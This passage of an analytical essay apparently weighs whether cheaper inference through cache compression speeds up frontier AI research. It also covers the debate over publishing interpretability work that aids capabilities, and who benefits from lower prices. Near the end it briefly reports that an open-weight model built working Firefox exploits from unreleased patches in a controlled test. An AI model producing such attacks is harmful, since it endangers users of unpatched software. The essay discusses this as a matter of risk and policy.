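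Some measures of progress would not reflect such a gain. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore use cheaper reinforcement learning to make a model much better at reasoning without changing its pretraining loss.

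Kaplan also reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the strongest models may still have used more. Operation counts are of little use for estimating what cache compression could save, because they leave out the time chips spend waiting for memory. A method that doubles the speed of generation can halve the chip time while barely changing the number of operations.

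Research now uses a lot of inference. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes experiments that take almost no human time but still use compute, and argues that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. In one project, AI agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour.

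Any large company can afford a single project at that price, so cheaper generation would matter mainly to a company that runs thousands of them, which may soon be normal. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* tracks how much OpenAI's own researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that allows a rough estimate of the effect:

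research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Suppose half of a company's research computing goes on generating text, and compression halves the computing needed for that. The same chips then do 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as much work, and progress speeds up by a factor of 1.33^0.45, or 1.14. If the savings also increased AI labour by a third, progress would speed up by a third, because the exponents on computing and labour add up to one. Both starting assumptions are generous, though, especially for models with latent attention.

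Researchers disagree about how much AI speeds up research. The evaluation organisation METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because Anthropic would also have had good reason to expand its research computing. If Tadepalli is right, saving compute matters more than METR's estimate implies. Outsiders can't easily check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

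Anthropic spends enough on compute for small savings to matter. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its computing and infrastructure bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, so a 1 percent saving would free about $100 million a quarter. Whether cache compression could save that much depends on how much of the money goes toward generating text. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate their compute, which would make such estimates less speculative.

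### Should researchers publish work that helps capabilities?

If cheaper inference can lead to stronger models, interpretability findings that make inference cheaper carry some risk. Interpretability researchers argued about a broader version of this problem in 2023, before reasoning models were widely used.

Nate Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, argued that researchers should keep private any findings that could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. Soares favoured a network across organisations whose members would share such findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to push the frontier. Soares didn't think the field was close to such findings yet, but argued that interpretability would produce serious capability gains before it succeeded on the large scale needed to make a real difference to safety.

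*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) collected several researchers' views. One researcher, identified only as Lucius, said safety requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training it, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who could do that could probably also build much better models, because developers had found the current designs mostly by guesswork.

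The post recommends deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would first show a few trusted people any work with high potential to advance capabilities, and would publish the rest widely. The post acknowledges that interpretability had produced very few capability gains, but predicts that its usefulness for safety and for capabilities will grow together.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was more worried about secrecy and paralysis. He thought that research likely to do direct harm when published is mostly not worth doing, and that the choice of projects therefore matters more than publication rules. Stephen Casper added that techniques for making models more interpretable often make them perform worse, so in many cases there is no capability gain to hide.

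In a reply to Soares, the forum user 1a3orn probably makes the best case for openness, because the argument accepts that publishing would speed up capabilities. 1a3orn compares interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which became good through thousands of small changes by their users, and would prefer a world where capabilities arrive six months sooner but everyone can look inside their models. The six months are an illustration, not an estimate, and someone who expects a larger acceleration could accept the reasoning and still favour secrecy.

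Christopher Potts of Stanford goes further in a later essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts wants researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to better models, and cites the study of attention sinks and outlier values as work that has already done so. Potts sees the prospect of better models, which worries Soares, as a reason to do more interpretability research.

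How much interpretability has contributed to cache compression depends on what counts as interpretability. Potts includes informal analysis, which would cover StreamingLLM and most of the eviction rules. If the term covers only research done to understand models, the one clearly documented case is ThinKV, which drew on Thought Anchors, and efficiency researchers developed most of the other methods on their own.

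On the narrower definition, keeping *Thought Anchors* private would probably have changed little, because RaaS, R-KV and LazyEviction already existed and random deletion does well without any analysis of attention. Withholding the paper might have delayed ThinKV's design, but it would also have kept the resampling method from other safety researchers. Efficiency research has also helped explain how models work. The planted-fact tests in *Random Attention*, an efficiency paper, showed how a model combines copies of a fact held in different heads.

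The past may be a poor guide, though. A comment on Soares's post notes that most advances in machine learning came from trying changes and keeping those that worked. This trial and error gets more expensive as models do, so capability researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas.

### Who benefits from lower prices

Even if cheaper inference never produced a stronger model, it would let more people use existing ones. Cache compression probably helps people with little hardware the most. A model on a small chip may be unable to finish a long trace without it, while the rack in Epoch AI's example has plenty of spare memory. Cache compression may therefore widen access considerably more than it improves performance.

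Safety researchers are among those who gain from cheaper inference, which would let them draw larger samples and study more models. The resampling in Thought Anchors took up to 288,000 continuations. However, a compressed cache changes what a model writes, so it is better suited to testing the compressed system than to studying how the original model reasons.

Cheaper inference also helps people who want to misuse models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the vulnerabilities from security patches that hadn't yet reached users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and add compression without asking its developer. If generation accounted for the full $1,000, a 23 percent saving would lower the cost to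 $770, which would hardly change a determined attacker's plans.

The spread of the models themselves matters more. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is mildly reassuring, but a poll of individuals could easily miss a small rise or attacks on companies.

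Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their greater computing power for defence, for example by finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. They expect this to work less well in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. If a defender can afford 1,000 times as many runs as an attacker, halving the price of a run doubles the number each can afford and leaves the ratio unchanged. But the lower price also brings in attackers who previously couldn't afford a single run.
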